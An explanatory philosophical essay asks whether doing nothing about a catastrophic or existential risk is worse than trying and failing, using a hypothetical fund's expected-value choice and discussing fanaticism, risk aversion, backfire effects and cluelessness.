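# Is It Worse to Do Nothing About a Catastrophic Risk Than to Try and Fail?

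## What is being compared: doing nothing, trying and failing

In *Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson uses the term for a chance, however small, of an outcome bad enough to count as a catastrophe. He takes the Spanish flu, which may have killed 50 to 100 million people, as a fair example of a global catastrophe. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and asteroid impacts could be others. Very few people could remove such a risk by themselves. A person, a charity or even a government can usually only lower it slightly, and in most cases the effort will turn out to have made no difference. The question is whether doing nothing about the risk is worse than trying in this way and failing.

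If an attempt changes nothing, the world ends up where inaction would have left it, except that somebody has spent time and money. Judged by results alone, the failed attempt is therefore slightly worse than doing nothing. Yet many people's first answer is that doing nothing is worse. If they are right, either inaction is worse in some way that doesn't show up in the result, or the claim is about the choice, made before anyone knows how things will turn out.

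No single text states and defends the claim that doing nothing about a catastrophic risk is worse than trying and failing. A defender has to piece it together from work on existential risk and expected value, the long debate over whether right and wrong depend on the facts or on the agent's evidence, the philosophy of omission, the law of attempts, and the psychology of blame and regret. The oldest related idea is the Christian sin of omission, a failure to do the good that one knows one should do. In the article *Whether a sin of omission is more grievous*, Thomas Aquinas held that transgressions are in general graver than omissions, though a particular omission may be graver than a particular transgression. But he was comparing omission with doing evil, and someone who tries to avert a disaster and fails has usually done no evil.

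### Catastrophes, omissions and attempts

The gravest catastrophic risks are existential. Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), defined these as risks that could either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently destroy most of its potential. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), finds extinction alone too narrow a test, since some other outcomes would be about as bad. A nuclear war might leave a remnant living at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never re-emerging, or an oppressive regime might take permanent control of the whole world. Extinction is also too broad a test, because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only with the heat death of the universe, and the catastrophe would be dying out early. An existential catastrophe is therefore premature human extinction, or a loss of humanity's prospects from which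 it cannot recover.

Doing nothing about a catastrophic risk is an omission only if the agent could have made a feasible contribution. A contribution is feasible if it has some chance of lowering the risk and doesn't demand more sacrifice than the agent can bear. Bostrom thinks that before the middle of the twentieth century the only significant existential risk was probably a comet or asteroid impact, and nobody alive then could have done anything about that.

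Everyone leaves a great deal undone at every moment. Babcock's *Cabining Criminal Omission Liability* gives the example of the quarterback Tom Brady, who fails to eat a sandwich and fails to advance rocket science every time he throws a touchdown pass. Courts narrow these omissions by looking for a duty to act. In philosophy, Clarke's *Negative Agency* takes a similar approach, on which a person unwittingly omits to do something if she ought to do it, has the ability and opportunity, believes that she can, does not do it, and is unaware of not doing it.

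An omission here is a feasible contribution that someone doesn't make, whether or not they ought to have made it. Including "ought" in the definition would settle too much in advance, because whether anyone ought to work on a catastrophic risk is a large part of the argument. The definition also leaves open whether an omission does harm or merely allows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* treats that distinction as separate from the one between action and inaction.

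A person can omit one thing while busy with another. In one of Clarke's examples, a walker at a fork takes the shorter left-hand path, aware of giving up the scenery on the right. The walker intentionally does not take the right-hand path, but does nothing further to avoid it. Similarly, a donor who pays for a school has done nothing about pandemics. "Doing nothing about the risk" therefore covers both an idle donor and one who does something else worthwhile, and an argument that works against the first may have no force against the second.

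An attempt requires more than activity in the right area. In *Criminal Attempts*, Yaffe (2014) treats an attempted crime as conduct guided by an intention that commits the agent to all the conditions of success. If the same holds for good ends, a foundation that funds a pandemic programme for publicity, and would be just as content if the programme did nothing, has not tried to prevent a pandemic, so it does not count as having tried and failed.

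Attempts can fail in two ways. A failure without effect uses up resources but changes neither the likelihood nor the severity of the catastrophe. A backfire makes the catastrophe more likely or worse. Graham's *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness* gives a small-scale example of a backfire. Gomez is looking for a wallet, and all of Chen's evidence indicates that flipping a switch will help by turning on the light. In fact, it will set off a bomb and kill twenty people. The claim that trying and failing is better than doing nothing sounds plausible when the failure has no effect, but Chen's attempt would obviously have worse results than doing nothing.

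### A fund with three options

Suppose a fund has $10 million. It can leave the money unused (Idle), spend it on a more reliable way of saving lives that doesn't address the catastrophic risk (Elsewhere), or try to reduce the risk (Try). Elsewhere saves 2,000 lives at $5,000 each. Try has a one-in-a-million chance, *p*, of averting a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people alive, and a chance *q* of causing such a catastrophe.

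The assumed cost of saving a life is realistic. *Our Top Charities*, a list of programmes recommended by the American charity evaluator GiveWell, gives estimated averages for 2022 to 2024 that range from $3,500 per life saved, for vitamin A supplements, to $5,500, for malaria nets. Treating the 2,000 lives as certain is a simplification.

The number *p* is the probability that the attempt prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. This differs from the probability of the catastrophe itself, which might be one in ten or one in ten thousand. Try can therefore fail without effect either because the catastrophe happens anyway or because it was never going to happen. In the second case, the fund may well believe that it succeeded.

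Likewise *q* is the probability that Try causes a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened. It covers only dangers that the fund has some reason to connect with Try. Greaves observes that even helping a stranger across the road could, through events nobody could foresee, lead to a totalitarian takeover a century later. But not helping could do so just as unforeseeably, so neither possibility helps anyone decide what to do.

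To compare a sure thing with a gamble, decision theorists usually turn to expected value. Take each possible outcome of an option, multiply its value by its probability, and add up the results:

EV = (probability₁ × value₁) + (probability₂ × value₂) + …

If a life saved counts as 1 and a life lost as −1, the expected value of Try is (*p* − *q*) × 8 billion, or 8,000 lives when *q* = 0.

| Option | What happens | Expected value, with *q* = 0 |
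|---|---|---|
| Idle | Nobody saved | 0 lives |
| Elsewhere | 2,000 saved for certain | 2,000 lives |
| Try | 8 billion saved with probability one in a million, otherwise nobody | 8,000 lives |

The 8,000 people Try is "expected" to save is an average weighted by probability. The word is misleading because Try cannot save 8,000 people, and in 999,999 cases out of a million it saves none. Catastrophes count in this average only according to their size and probability. Stefánsson compares a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths with one certain death. Both come to one expected death, although some economists would call the first risk more catastrophic.

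The example also assumes a known probability, one in a million, to keep the arithmetic clear. A fund would rarely have such a figure. Scientists can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact with good confidence, but Stefánsson points out that for other risks, people may know only that one outcome is more likely than another, or only that a catastrophe is possible. Precise probabilities are not available for geo-engineering, for example.

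### Four senses of "worse"

With the numbers in place, the puzzle comes apart into questions about outcomes, choices, blame and regret.

A failed Try, even one that has no effect, leaves the world worse off than Idle by whatever the $10 million was worth, and worse off than Elsewhere by 2,000 lives. So the claim that doing nothing is worse is false when only outcomes are compared, however good the intentions behind the attempt.

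The fund's choice has to be judged differently from the outcome, because the fund must choose before knowing what will happen. The blog post *Increasingly Subjective 'Oughts'* (2010) adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which ten lives are in danger and the agent has five options. One of A and B will save all ten people and the other will cause all ten to die, but the agent cannot find out which. C is certain to save nine, D one, and E five. Clearly the agent ought to choose C, even though it is certain not to be the best option, since either A or B would have saved all ten. If an option can be right even though it is sure to miss the best outcome, then Try might be right even though it will almost certainly achieve nothing.

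Bostrom gives a historical example with the same structure. Before the first atomic bomb test, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Scientists now know that this was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk of its time because, given what was known then, there was some chance of disaster. A week spent checking the calculation would have been worthwhile for a physicist, even though there was no disaster to avert.

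Not everyone accepts judging choices by the evidence in this way. *Not knowing everything that matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, explains and criticises Parfit's proposal to separate several senses of "wrong": wrong given all the facts, wrong given the agent's beliefs, and wrong given the evidence. Someone who takes a baby's candy for fun, not knowing it is poisoned, acts wrongly given their beliefs but in fact saves the baby's life.

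Graham thinks that splitting the word up like this avoids a real disagreement, because a conscientious person who wonders "what would be morally wrong for me to do?" has one question in mind. Subjectivists hold that the answer depends entirely on how the world seems from the agent's perspective, and Objectivists that it depends entirely on how the world is. This matters to the fund. Suppose that Objectivism is true, that one must always do what is in fact best, and that the facts already settle whether Try would work. Then, with *q* = 0, choosing Try is wrong in all but one case in a million, and the fund cannot tell which case it is in. Critics usually object that such a morality is no use to anyone who has to decide. Graham replies that they seldom explain what being "usable" would involve. That may be so, but a fund deciding where to send $10 million can only work from the evidence it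 has, so the case for Try has to rest on that evidence.

Blame concerns the agent. Graham's Objectivist says that Chen does wrong in flipping the switch but is blameless, and would have been to blame for *not* flipping it, because as far as Chen knew, the light would help Gomez and harm nobody. So a person can deserve blame for failing to help, even when helping would have killed twenty people. This comes close to what defenders of the claim want, but Chen had every reason to expect success without any sacrifice, whereas the fund faces million-to-one odds and gives up 2,000 lives to take them. Criminal law deals with the reverse case, in which someone tries to do harm and fails. Yaffe notes that every mature legal system treats attempted crimes as crimes, including a shot that misses. Whether a hit deserves more blame than a miss, when only chance separates them, is part of the problem of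 moral luck.

Finally, "regret" can mean a feeling, the wish that one had chosen otherwise, or a quantity, the gap between the outcome one got and the best one could have got. The rule of minimax regret aims to keep the quantity small. The feeling may not match the quantity, since the fund's trustees could feel at peace about a failed attempt that led to 2,000 more deaths than their best option would have.

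### When there may be no second attempt

People have learned to manage most dangers through trial and error. Bostrom lists car accidents, poisonous foods, epidemics and both world wars among the disasters that shaped how people cope with danger. With existential risks, however, "there is no opportunity to learn from errors." People can't wait to see what happens and then limit the damage, so protection has to come from foresight and a willingness to pay for precautions against things nobody has ever witnessed.

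This needs some qualification for a single attempt. A grant can fail while the catastrophe is still ahead, and then that fund or another can study the failure and try again. But nobody can repeat the last attempt before the catastrophe. After an extinction, nobody can correct an attempt that backfired and caused it, or make up for the years of inaction that preceded it.

According to Stefánsson, a common defence of maximising expected utility is that people who do so can expect to do better in the long run. A fund that could play Try many millions of times would save about 8,000 lives per round on average. But the fund plays only once, or perhaps a few times, and there are no more rounds after an existential catastrophe, so this defence does not apply. A defender of Try has to rely on the other common justification, that maximising expected utility follows from principles of rational preference.

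Blame and felt regret require survivors. If humanity dies out, nobody is left to blame the people who did nothing, and those people are not there to be sorry. Similarly, Bostrom remarks in a footnote that only a fool would bet on human extinction, because the winner could never collect. Under the worldwide dictatorship in Greaves's list, however, people would have a long time to think about who might have prevented it. Regret as a quantity does not depend on survivors in either case, since it only compares what happened with what would have happened under another choice.

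## The argument from expected value

The case for trying is strongest when it concerns the choice as it looks before anyone knows the result. It has four premises:

1. The contribution has a real chance of averting a catastrophe.
2. The catastrophe would be vast.
3. Contributing costs little by comparison.
4. People who must choose before they know the outcome should rank their options by expected value.

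If all four are true, not trying was the worse choice, even if the attempt would have failed.

If the fund counts only present lives and *q* = 0, Try has a higher expected value than Elsewhere when *p* × 8 billion is more than the 2,000 people Elsewhere saves, which means *p* must be above one in four million. Idle saves nobody, so Try has a higher expected value than Idle whenever *p* is above zero. The assumed *p* of one in a million exceeds both thresholds, but it is only an assumption. If the attempt might backfire, *p* − *q* must exceed them instead.

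### A real chance of working

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley list measures that the US government could fund against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. The measures include prototype vaccines for the most dangerous families of viruses and a network that checks wastewater for new pathogens. They expect the whole package to cost under $400 billion over ten years and to lower the probability of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

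To make this plausible, they imagine an enormous set of worlds like ours in 2025 that differ in everything people are uncertain about. They claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of these worlds. This figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, but they consider it a low bar and think five in 1,000 (0.5 percentage points) is a better estimate.

If every dollar contributes equally to the 0.1-point reduction in risk, $10 million buys a one in 40 million chance of preventing the catastrophe. Try would then save 200 lives in expectation, or 1,000 on the higher estimate, both well short of Elsewhere's 2,000. The first $10 million spent on a neglected problem probably does more than the average, and Shulman and Thornley note that the best measures in the package are more cost-effective than the package as a whole. So the fund may well find a project ten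 times better than average, which it would need for Try to match Elsewhere on the lower estimate.

### The interests of people alive today

Shulman and Thornley address governments, which use a more lenient standard than GiveWell does. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a risk of global catastrophe of at least 17%, or about 1.85% per decade. The average American then has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

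If a catastrophe kills at least 5 billion out of fewer than 9 billion people, cutting its probability by 0.1 percentage points lowers each person's risk of death by at least 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation. American agencies convert lives into money using the "value of a statistical life", which they derive from what people will pay, or what extra wages they demand, for small changes in their own risk of death. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure that the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays everything now and the benefit arrives only after ten years. Discounting at 7% a year leaves $646 billion. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans alive today, which is more than the $400 billion cost.

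Most of these assumptions are cautious, and with less cautious ones the benefits come to over twenty times the cost. The weak point is the assumption that the package lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On the cautious assumptions, the benefits fall below the cost if the reduction is less than about 0.06 points.

The argument is attractive largely because it needs no premise about future generations, but the question it settles is narrower than the fund's. At roughly $2.2 million per American life saved, the package costs much less than the government already spends per life on many transport safety measures. If we count everyone in the world, the package saves at least 5 million lives in expectation, at up to $80,000 each, whereas GiveWell's charities save a life for about $5,000. So doing nothing about catastrophic risk is the worse choice for a government that spends at its usual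 rates, but it may not be for a fund that buys malaria nets instead.

### Future generations and Maxipok

One way for such small chances to outweigh malaria nets is to count everyone who could live if humanity survives. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom estimated that civilisation might support the equivalent of 10⁵² human lives. Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2019) quotes Bostrom's conclusion that, even if this estimate has only a 1% chance of being correct, lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. (That is 10²⁰ lives, but multiplying the figures gives 10³⁰.) With these stakes, one chance in 40 million far outweighs malaria nets.

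Bostrom also proposed a rule of thumb, Maxipok, for anyone pursuing the impartial good: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, rejects this rule while accepting that the long-term future matters most. It splits the expected value that an action *x* adds, relative to a baseline *b* of wasting the money, into two parts:

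ΔEV = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

P is the probability that humanity avoids existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if it does. An action can add expected value by making survival more likely (raising P) or by making the future better if humanity survives (raising K).

Suppose terrorists will soon have bioweapons that could kill everyone, creating a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove this risk, but it would also lock in authoritarian control and permanently make the future 5% less valuable. If K_b is 1, removing the extinction risk contributes +0.01 and the loss of future value contributes −0.05. Maxipok favours the world government, even though it makes the future worse in expectation.

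Maxipok would be safe if every possible future were either very good or nearly worthless, and no action could lead to anything in between. One possible reason to expect this is that any decent civilisation will eventually reach a near-perfect state, but *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care. A second is that value may have an upper limit, which many futures would come close to. But suffering doesn't seem to have a limit, so bad futures could still differ enormously. A third is that the best uses of resources may be so much better than the rest that only they matter. Even then, groups with different values might divide space between them, and the total value would depend on their shares.

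This means that the fund's Elsewhere option could be work on how well the future goes, if there is one, instead of malaria nets. For example, the fund could support work on who will control the resources of other star systems. The 10⁵² lives then count towards both options, so the size of the future no longer settles the choice in favour of Try.

### How a high risk can lower the stakes

It seems obvious that the higher a risk is, the more important it is to reduce it. Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward* (2023), argues that for existential risk this is usually false. In his simplest model, every century of human existence has the same value *v*, and every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

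V = v × (1 − r) / r

If the risk is 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth nearly a thousand.

Suppose someone lowers this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks as they are. The chance of surviving the century goes up by *f* × *r*. Survival is worth *v* for this century plus V for what follows, which add up to *v*/*r*. Multiplying the two cancels *r*, so the gain is *f* × *v*. Halving the risk is therefore worth the same whether it takes the risk from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Removing this century's risk is worth only *v*, the value of one century, because the same risk returns in the next.

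Pessimism about the risk weakens the argument even more when reductions are measured in percentage points. Removing 0.1 points is worth half a century when the risk is 0.2%, but only a two-hundredth of a century when it is 20%.

Thorstad gives the example of an action that reduces this century's risk by one trillionth. The action is worth a trillionth of a century, and he thinks that lifting several people out of poverty may well be worth more. That seems right, because if a century means 8 billion people living for 100 years, a trillionth of it is less than one year of one person's life.

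The fund is in a better position. With a risk of 20% and *p* at one in a million, Try is worth five millionths of a century, or 4 million years of life. If each person saved by Elsewhere lives another 60 years, Elsewhere is worth 120,000 years, so Try wins easily even on Thorstad's model. If *p* is one in 40 million, Try is worth 100,000 years and narrowly loses. The model removes Try's astronomical margin, so the choice depends on *p* again.

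Thorstad considers whether other assumptions would make the stakes astronomical again. Assuming that future centuries will be better than this one helps only a little. Even if value grows with the square of time, cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth is worth less than five times as much as the present century. If value doesn't grow, cutting the risk by a tenth in every century is worth five-ninths as much as the present century.

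The most promising assumption, which Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan, is that humanity is passing through a "time of perils" and will be much safer afterwards. If the perils last two centuries and the risk then falls from 20% to 0.1%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the risk falls to 0.01%, the same cut is worth 160. But if the perils last fifty centuries, it is again worth about a tenth of a century. Thorstad compares this to someone with a 20% chance of dying each day. Spending heavily on survival makes sense if the danger lasts only a weekend. If it lasts all year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, so they would do better to spend the money enjoying the time they have.

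He doubts that the dangerous period will be short. People who expect humanity to grow wiser seldom explain how wisdom would reduce the risk so much, and if new technology made the present dangerous, further advances could make the future more dangerous.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to give humanity a very high or very low probability of surviving for a billion years. Even a modest probability of lasting safety changes Thorstad's result. Someone who gives 5% to the case worth 160 centuries and 95% to the one worth a tenth of a century gets an average of about eight centuries, roughly 80 times the pessimist's figure. This is a good reply, but nearly all the value of trying then comes from the 5% case, and it isn't clear what evidence could support 5% over 0.5%.

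### What the attempt costs

If the stakes are vast enough, $10 million is a small cost by comparison, and so is each further $10 million until no money is left for anything else. In *The Black Hole Challenge*, Munthe (2019) argues that existential risks threaten to take the resources of every other project in this way. His main concern is how much to spend on investigating a poorly understood risk before deciding what to do. With ordinary risks, making a decision eventually matters more than learning more, but that point never seems to come when the risk is existential.

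Munthe compares this argument to Pascal's wager, on which even a small chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to practise religion. He argues that people who urge action on existential risk should explain either where to stop or why they don't also urge everyone to go to mass. Olle Häggström, who wrote a book on existential risks, replies that religions differ on how to escape damnation, so the wager doesn't favour any of them. Munthe answers that there are just as many imaginable ways for the world to end. Häggström also says that there is better evidence for existential risks than for hell, but Munthe asks how much evidence is enough and thinks any threshold would be arbitrary. Häggström adds that he and others want only moderate efforts, but Munthe sees nothing in their reasoning that would justify moderation.

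Ranking by expected value, though, takes evidence into account without setting a threshold. Better evidence changes the probabilities, and a risk of one in a hundred gets far more weight than a risk of one in a trillion. When the stakes are finite, there is also a point at which to stop spending. Counting only the 8 billion people alive now, the fund should keep spending until another $10 million would lower the risk by less than one in four million, and then buy malaria nets. Similarly, Shulman and Thornley estimate that a measure costing $1 trillion would be too expensive for the United States alone if it lowered the risk by only 0.1 percentage points. With 10⁵² lives at stake, the stopping point is too far away to limit spending in practice. Shulman and Thornley say that the argument from future generations "overshoots" for this reason. Under that argument, governments would have to impose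 extreme sacrifices on living people for minuscule reductions in risk, which no democracy would accept for long.

Munthe wants to keep the strong reasons for precaution but limit them. One proposal is to identify an option that is "good enough" in absolute terms, after which further precaution becomes much harder to justify. Nobody would then have to give up clean drinking water to fund an escape into space. He admits that he can't yet say what makes an option good enough. He slightly prefers the practical solution of setting end points and exit points in advance. People are reluctant to start vague, endless projects or to stop the ones they have started. Without limits, they would either ignore existential risks or spend far too much on lesser ones. The limits can be somewhat arbitrary, like the fund's $10 million.

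### Tiny probabilities

The fourth premise leads to a similar problem. If we should always choose the option with the highest expected value, then we should give up any sure good, however large, for a tiny chance of a large enough one. Philosophers call this fanaticism. In Bostrom's story of Pascal's mugging, a stranger talks Pascal into handing over his wallet by promising an enormous reward. Pascal thinks the promise is almost certainly false, but the reward is so large that its expected value still exceeds that of the wallet.

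Tarsney finds it hard to accept that anyone must give up a lot of good for a roughly 10⁻³⁰ chance of success. He thinks taking such a chance is "rationally optional" rather than irrational. He derives this from stochastic dominance, a more modest principle than the alternative of ignoring probabilities below some cut-off.

One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance for some level. Rejecting dominated options is among the weakest requirements of rationality. Try dominates Idle if *q* = 0 and the money has no other use, because Try offers the same prospects plus a small chance of saving 8 billion people. But neither Try nor Elsewhere dominates the other, because Elsewhere is much more likely to save at least 2,000 people and only Try can save 8 billion.

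Tarsney includes the fund's uncertainty about how much value there is in the rest of the world. Elsewhere raises total value to a given level if the rest of the world falls short of that level by up to 2,000 lives. Try does so if the rest falls short by up to 8 billion lives and the one-in-a-million attempt succeeds. When the fund is very uncertain about the rest, a shortfall in the wider range is about four million times as likely as one in the narrower range. Since Try has only a one-in-a-million chance of success, it is about four times as likely as Elsewhere to make the difference between missing the level and reaching it. If Try has this kind of advantage at every level, it dominates Elsewhere, and the fund ought to choose it whatever its attitude to risk.

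This no longer works when the probability of success is tiny. If Try has a 10⁻³⁰ chance of success, it can raise the chance of reaching any given level of value by at most 10⁻³⁰, however valuable success would be. Elsewhere will then normally have a higher chance of reaching some levels, and the fund may choose either option.

It is odd that uncertainty about things the fund can't affect should determine what it ought to do. Tarsney defends this conclusion, and thinks such uncertainty is unavoidable for anyone who cares about the total value in the world. People who care only about the lives their money can affect may not be convinced.

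Few real decisions involve probabilities like 10⁻³⁰. According to *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the worry is unlikely to apply to work on a risk of one in ten or one in a hundred, or even one a few orders of magnitude smaller. The fund's own chance of making the difference is much smaller than the risk it works on, as it is for most people who contribute a small share to a joint effort. But at one in 40 million, that chance is still vastly larger than 10⁻³⁰.

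### Aversion to risk

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) doubts the fourth premise for a different reason. A birdwatcher can visit one nature reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second reserve has the higher expected value, 50, but it seems rational to choose the first.

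The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility allows for this. It starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by R(*p*), where *p* is the probability of getting at least that much. For a moderately risk-averse person, R(*p*) might be *p*¹·⁵. An even chance then counts as about 0.35, so the gamble is worth only about 35 species.

Pettigrew applies the theory to a donor who can keep their money, give it to a Happy Future Fund that lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, or give it to a Quiet End Foundation that raises that probability by the same amount. A long, happy future has a probability of one in 100,000. A long, miserable future would be as bad as the happy one would be good, but its probability is one in ten million. Most of the remaining probability goes to a future between these two. Because the happy future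 is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, the Happy Future Fund has by far the highest expected utility.

With R(*p*) = *p*¹·⁵, the order reverses, and the Quiet End Foundation comes first, doing nothing second and the Happy Future Fund last. The weight of the happy future shrinks from one in 100,000 to about three in 100 million, while the weight of the miserable one grows to 15 in 100 million, almost five times the weight of the happy one.

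This ranking holds for any initial probability of extinction. But at this degree of risk aversion, it fails if the happy future is more than about two and a half times as good as Pettigrew assumes. It can also fail if the donation makes good futures more likely relative to miserable ones. Pettigrew doesn't advise anyone to hasten extinction, and says he doesn't know what to conclude.

He does suggest that the argument may apply even to people who don't mind risk, because they are choosing for others who do, just as the leader of a roped party of hikers should turn back if some of the others would rather not risk a fall. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that a more natural reason to turn back is to avoid exposing people to serious harm without their consent. They add that future people's attitudes to risk can't guide the choice, since the choice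 may affect who will exist and what their attitudes will be. They also argue that someone who fears a miserable future should work against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. If a miserable future becomes less likely by a given amount, it is better for a happy or middling future to become more likely by that amount than for extinction to do so. An attempt to hasten extinction might also go wrong and make a miserable future more likely.

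Pettigrew's result also requires a possible future that is worse than extinction. If only present lives count, and the worst that can happen is that all 8 billion people die, risk aversion makes Try more attractive. As long as the catastrophe is unlikely, the same rule gives a small reduction in its probability about one and a half times its usual weight. Try is then worth roughly 12,000 lives, compared with 2,000 for Elsewhere. A fund that still prefers Elsewhere because Try will probably achieve nothing is more worried about having made no difference itself than about how the world turns out.

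### A better choice with a worse result

The argument from expected value ranks the options by what the fund could know when it chose. It does not make the result of a failed Try any better. The failure is hardly evidence that the ranking was wrong, since the fund expected Try to fail. But if the trustees had known for certain beforehand that Try would fail, *p* would have been zero, and they should have chosen Elsewhere.

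## Attempts that leave things worse than inaction

So far, *q*, the chance of causing a catastrophe, has been set to zero. If it isn't zero, Try beats Idle only when *p* is greater than *q*. With *p* at one in a million, Try beats Elsewhere only when *q* is below 0.75 in a million, because *p* − *q* has to exceed one in four million. At *q* = 0.5 in a million, Try saves 4,000 lives in expectation. At 0.9 in a million it saves 800, which is better than leaving the money unused but worse than buying malaria nets. At 1.2 in a million it loses 1,600 lives in expectation, and doing nothing would be better.

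These thresholds apply if a death the fund causes is no worse than one it fails to prevent. Someone who gives extra weight to harms they cause would want an even lower *q*.

If 10⁵² future lives count, Elsewhere's 2,000 lives are too few to affect the choice, which then depends on whether *p* is greater than *q*. The huge number doesn't strengthen the case for trying, because it multiplies the possible loss as well as the possible gain. An attempt that is very slightly harmful on balance therefore has an enormous expected loss.

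### Why the sign is hard to know

Suppose the fund's advisers can estimate both numbers to within a factor of two, putting *p* between 0.5 and 2 in a million and *q* between 0.4 and 1.6 in a million. Then *p* − *q* lies between −1.1 and +1.6 in a million. The advisers can be confident that the net effect is tiny, but they can't say whether Try helps or harms, because the two numbers are close and the errors in both carry over to the difference.

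Experience won't show whether a fund's programme reduces or increases the risk of a catastrophe, because a catastrophe will almost never follow in either case. To tell a helpful programme from a harmful one by results, someone would have to run each one millions of times and count the catastrophes.

An attempt can also fail the test even though it is probably harmless, which trustees will miss if they consider only the most likely outcome. If there is a 90% chance that Try carries no danger and a 10% chance that *q* is 8 in a million, the average *q* is 0.8 in a million. Try is then worth 1,600 lives, which is less than Elsewhere.

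Some attempts to reduce a risk, such as a network that checks wastewater for new pathogens, are clearly more likely to help than to harm. It is hard to see how such a network would start a pandemic. The risk of making things worse is a greater worry when the work involves handling, studying or publicising the dangerous thing itself.

### How well-meant efforts backfire

Warnings can spread knowledge that makes a danger worse. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote that his side had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. When many people could each release such information, the one who most underestimates the danger is likely to release it. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse.

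Early campaigners who warned about the dangers of AI may have attracted people to building it. In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session from July 2026, the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni discusses this as a case where a new consideration made an apparently good project doubtful. A questioner disagrees, arguing that the campaigners misjudged a risk they knew about, since Bostrom coined the term "attention hazard" in 2011 and people were already making the complaint in 2015. DiGiovanni replies that the campaigners knew about the risk only in general terms and gave it too little weight because they couldn't see the specific ways it would happen.

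People can also speed up a hazardous technology by trying to develop it before an enemy does. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that warned of a German atomic bomb and urged support for American research. Germany never came close to building one, and Einstein told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would never have lifted a finger if he had known the Germans would fail. British research probably did more than the letter to start the full American programme. Einstein couldn't have known in 1939 that the German work would fail, so signing may still have been the right choice on the evidence he had.

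A current example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which researchers use to align AI models with human values by training them on people's ratings of the models' answers. But Sterri and Skjelbred note in *Automation and Its Discontents* that such techniques arguably also made the models reliable enough to sell, and so may have accelerated AI development.

Protection can encourage people to take more risk. Humphry Davy's safety lamp of 1815 let miners carry a light with less danger of igniting the explosive gas in coal seams. A parliamentary committee found in 1835 that more miners had died in Durham and Northumberland in the eighteen years after the lamp came into use than in the eighteen years before. Owners had opened seams previously too dangerous to work. But the coalfield was also growing, so the lamp may still have made each miner safer.

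An attempt may also crowd out a better one. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, cites Emily Clough's worry that when charities pay for health services in poor countries, governments may become less inclined to provide good health care themselves, and citizens less inclined to demand it. This counts against some versions of Elsewhere as well as Try. A weak pandemic programme could do similar damage if it persuaded a government that somebody was already dealing with the problem.

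Finally, reducing one risk can raise another. DiGiovanni's clearest example is campaigns to get people to eat less beef. Diners might switch to chicken or fish, which takes many more animals for the same amount of meat. Many people who cared about animals thought the campaigns were plainly good until they considered this. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, sees the same danger in work against extinction, because some ways of making sure that humanity survives and spreads could make astronomical suffering more likely. He would therefore generally limit such work to measures that reduce the risk of vast suffering, or at least don't increase it. He also thinks the purpose of taking a risk matters. It seems right to drive a little too fast to get a badly injured person to hospital, even though this endangers pedestrians, but not merely to increase someone's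 pleasure.

### Effects nobody can trace

The fund can look for these dangers in advance, but it can't trace everything else its choice will cause over the coming centuries. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that this leaves people with no idea which acts have the best consequences, so a theory that judges acts by their consequences can't guide anyone.

Greaves accepts much of the description. Someone who stops to help an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which sperm fertilises the egg. Everything that child does, and everything that follows from it, is then partly a result of helping the old lady. More and more people owe their existence to the delay as the generations pass, so such effects do not fade like ripples on a pond, as the philosophers G. E. Moore and J. J.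 C. Smart hoped they would.

The good and bad effects are also unlikely to cancel out. If a walker tosses a coin before every step and goes forward on heads and back on tails, the average distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps, reaching about 80 steps after 10,000 tosses. Similarly, the total of countless random effects will usually be far larger than the good of helping one person across a road. So nobody can be much more than 50% confident that one act will in fact have better results than another.

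Greaves denies that this makes choosing impossible, because a distant disaster is as likely to follow from not helping the old lady as from helping her. Such effects therefore drop out of the expected values. (They may not drop out for someone who thinks causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, which is where the paralysis argument begins.)

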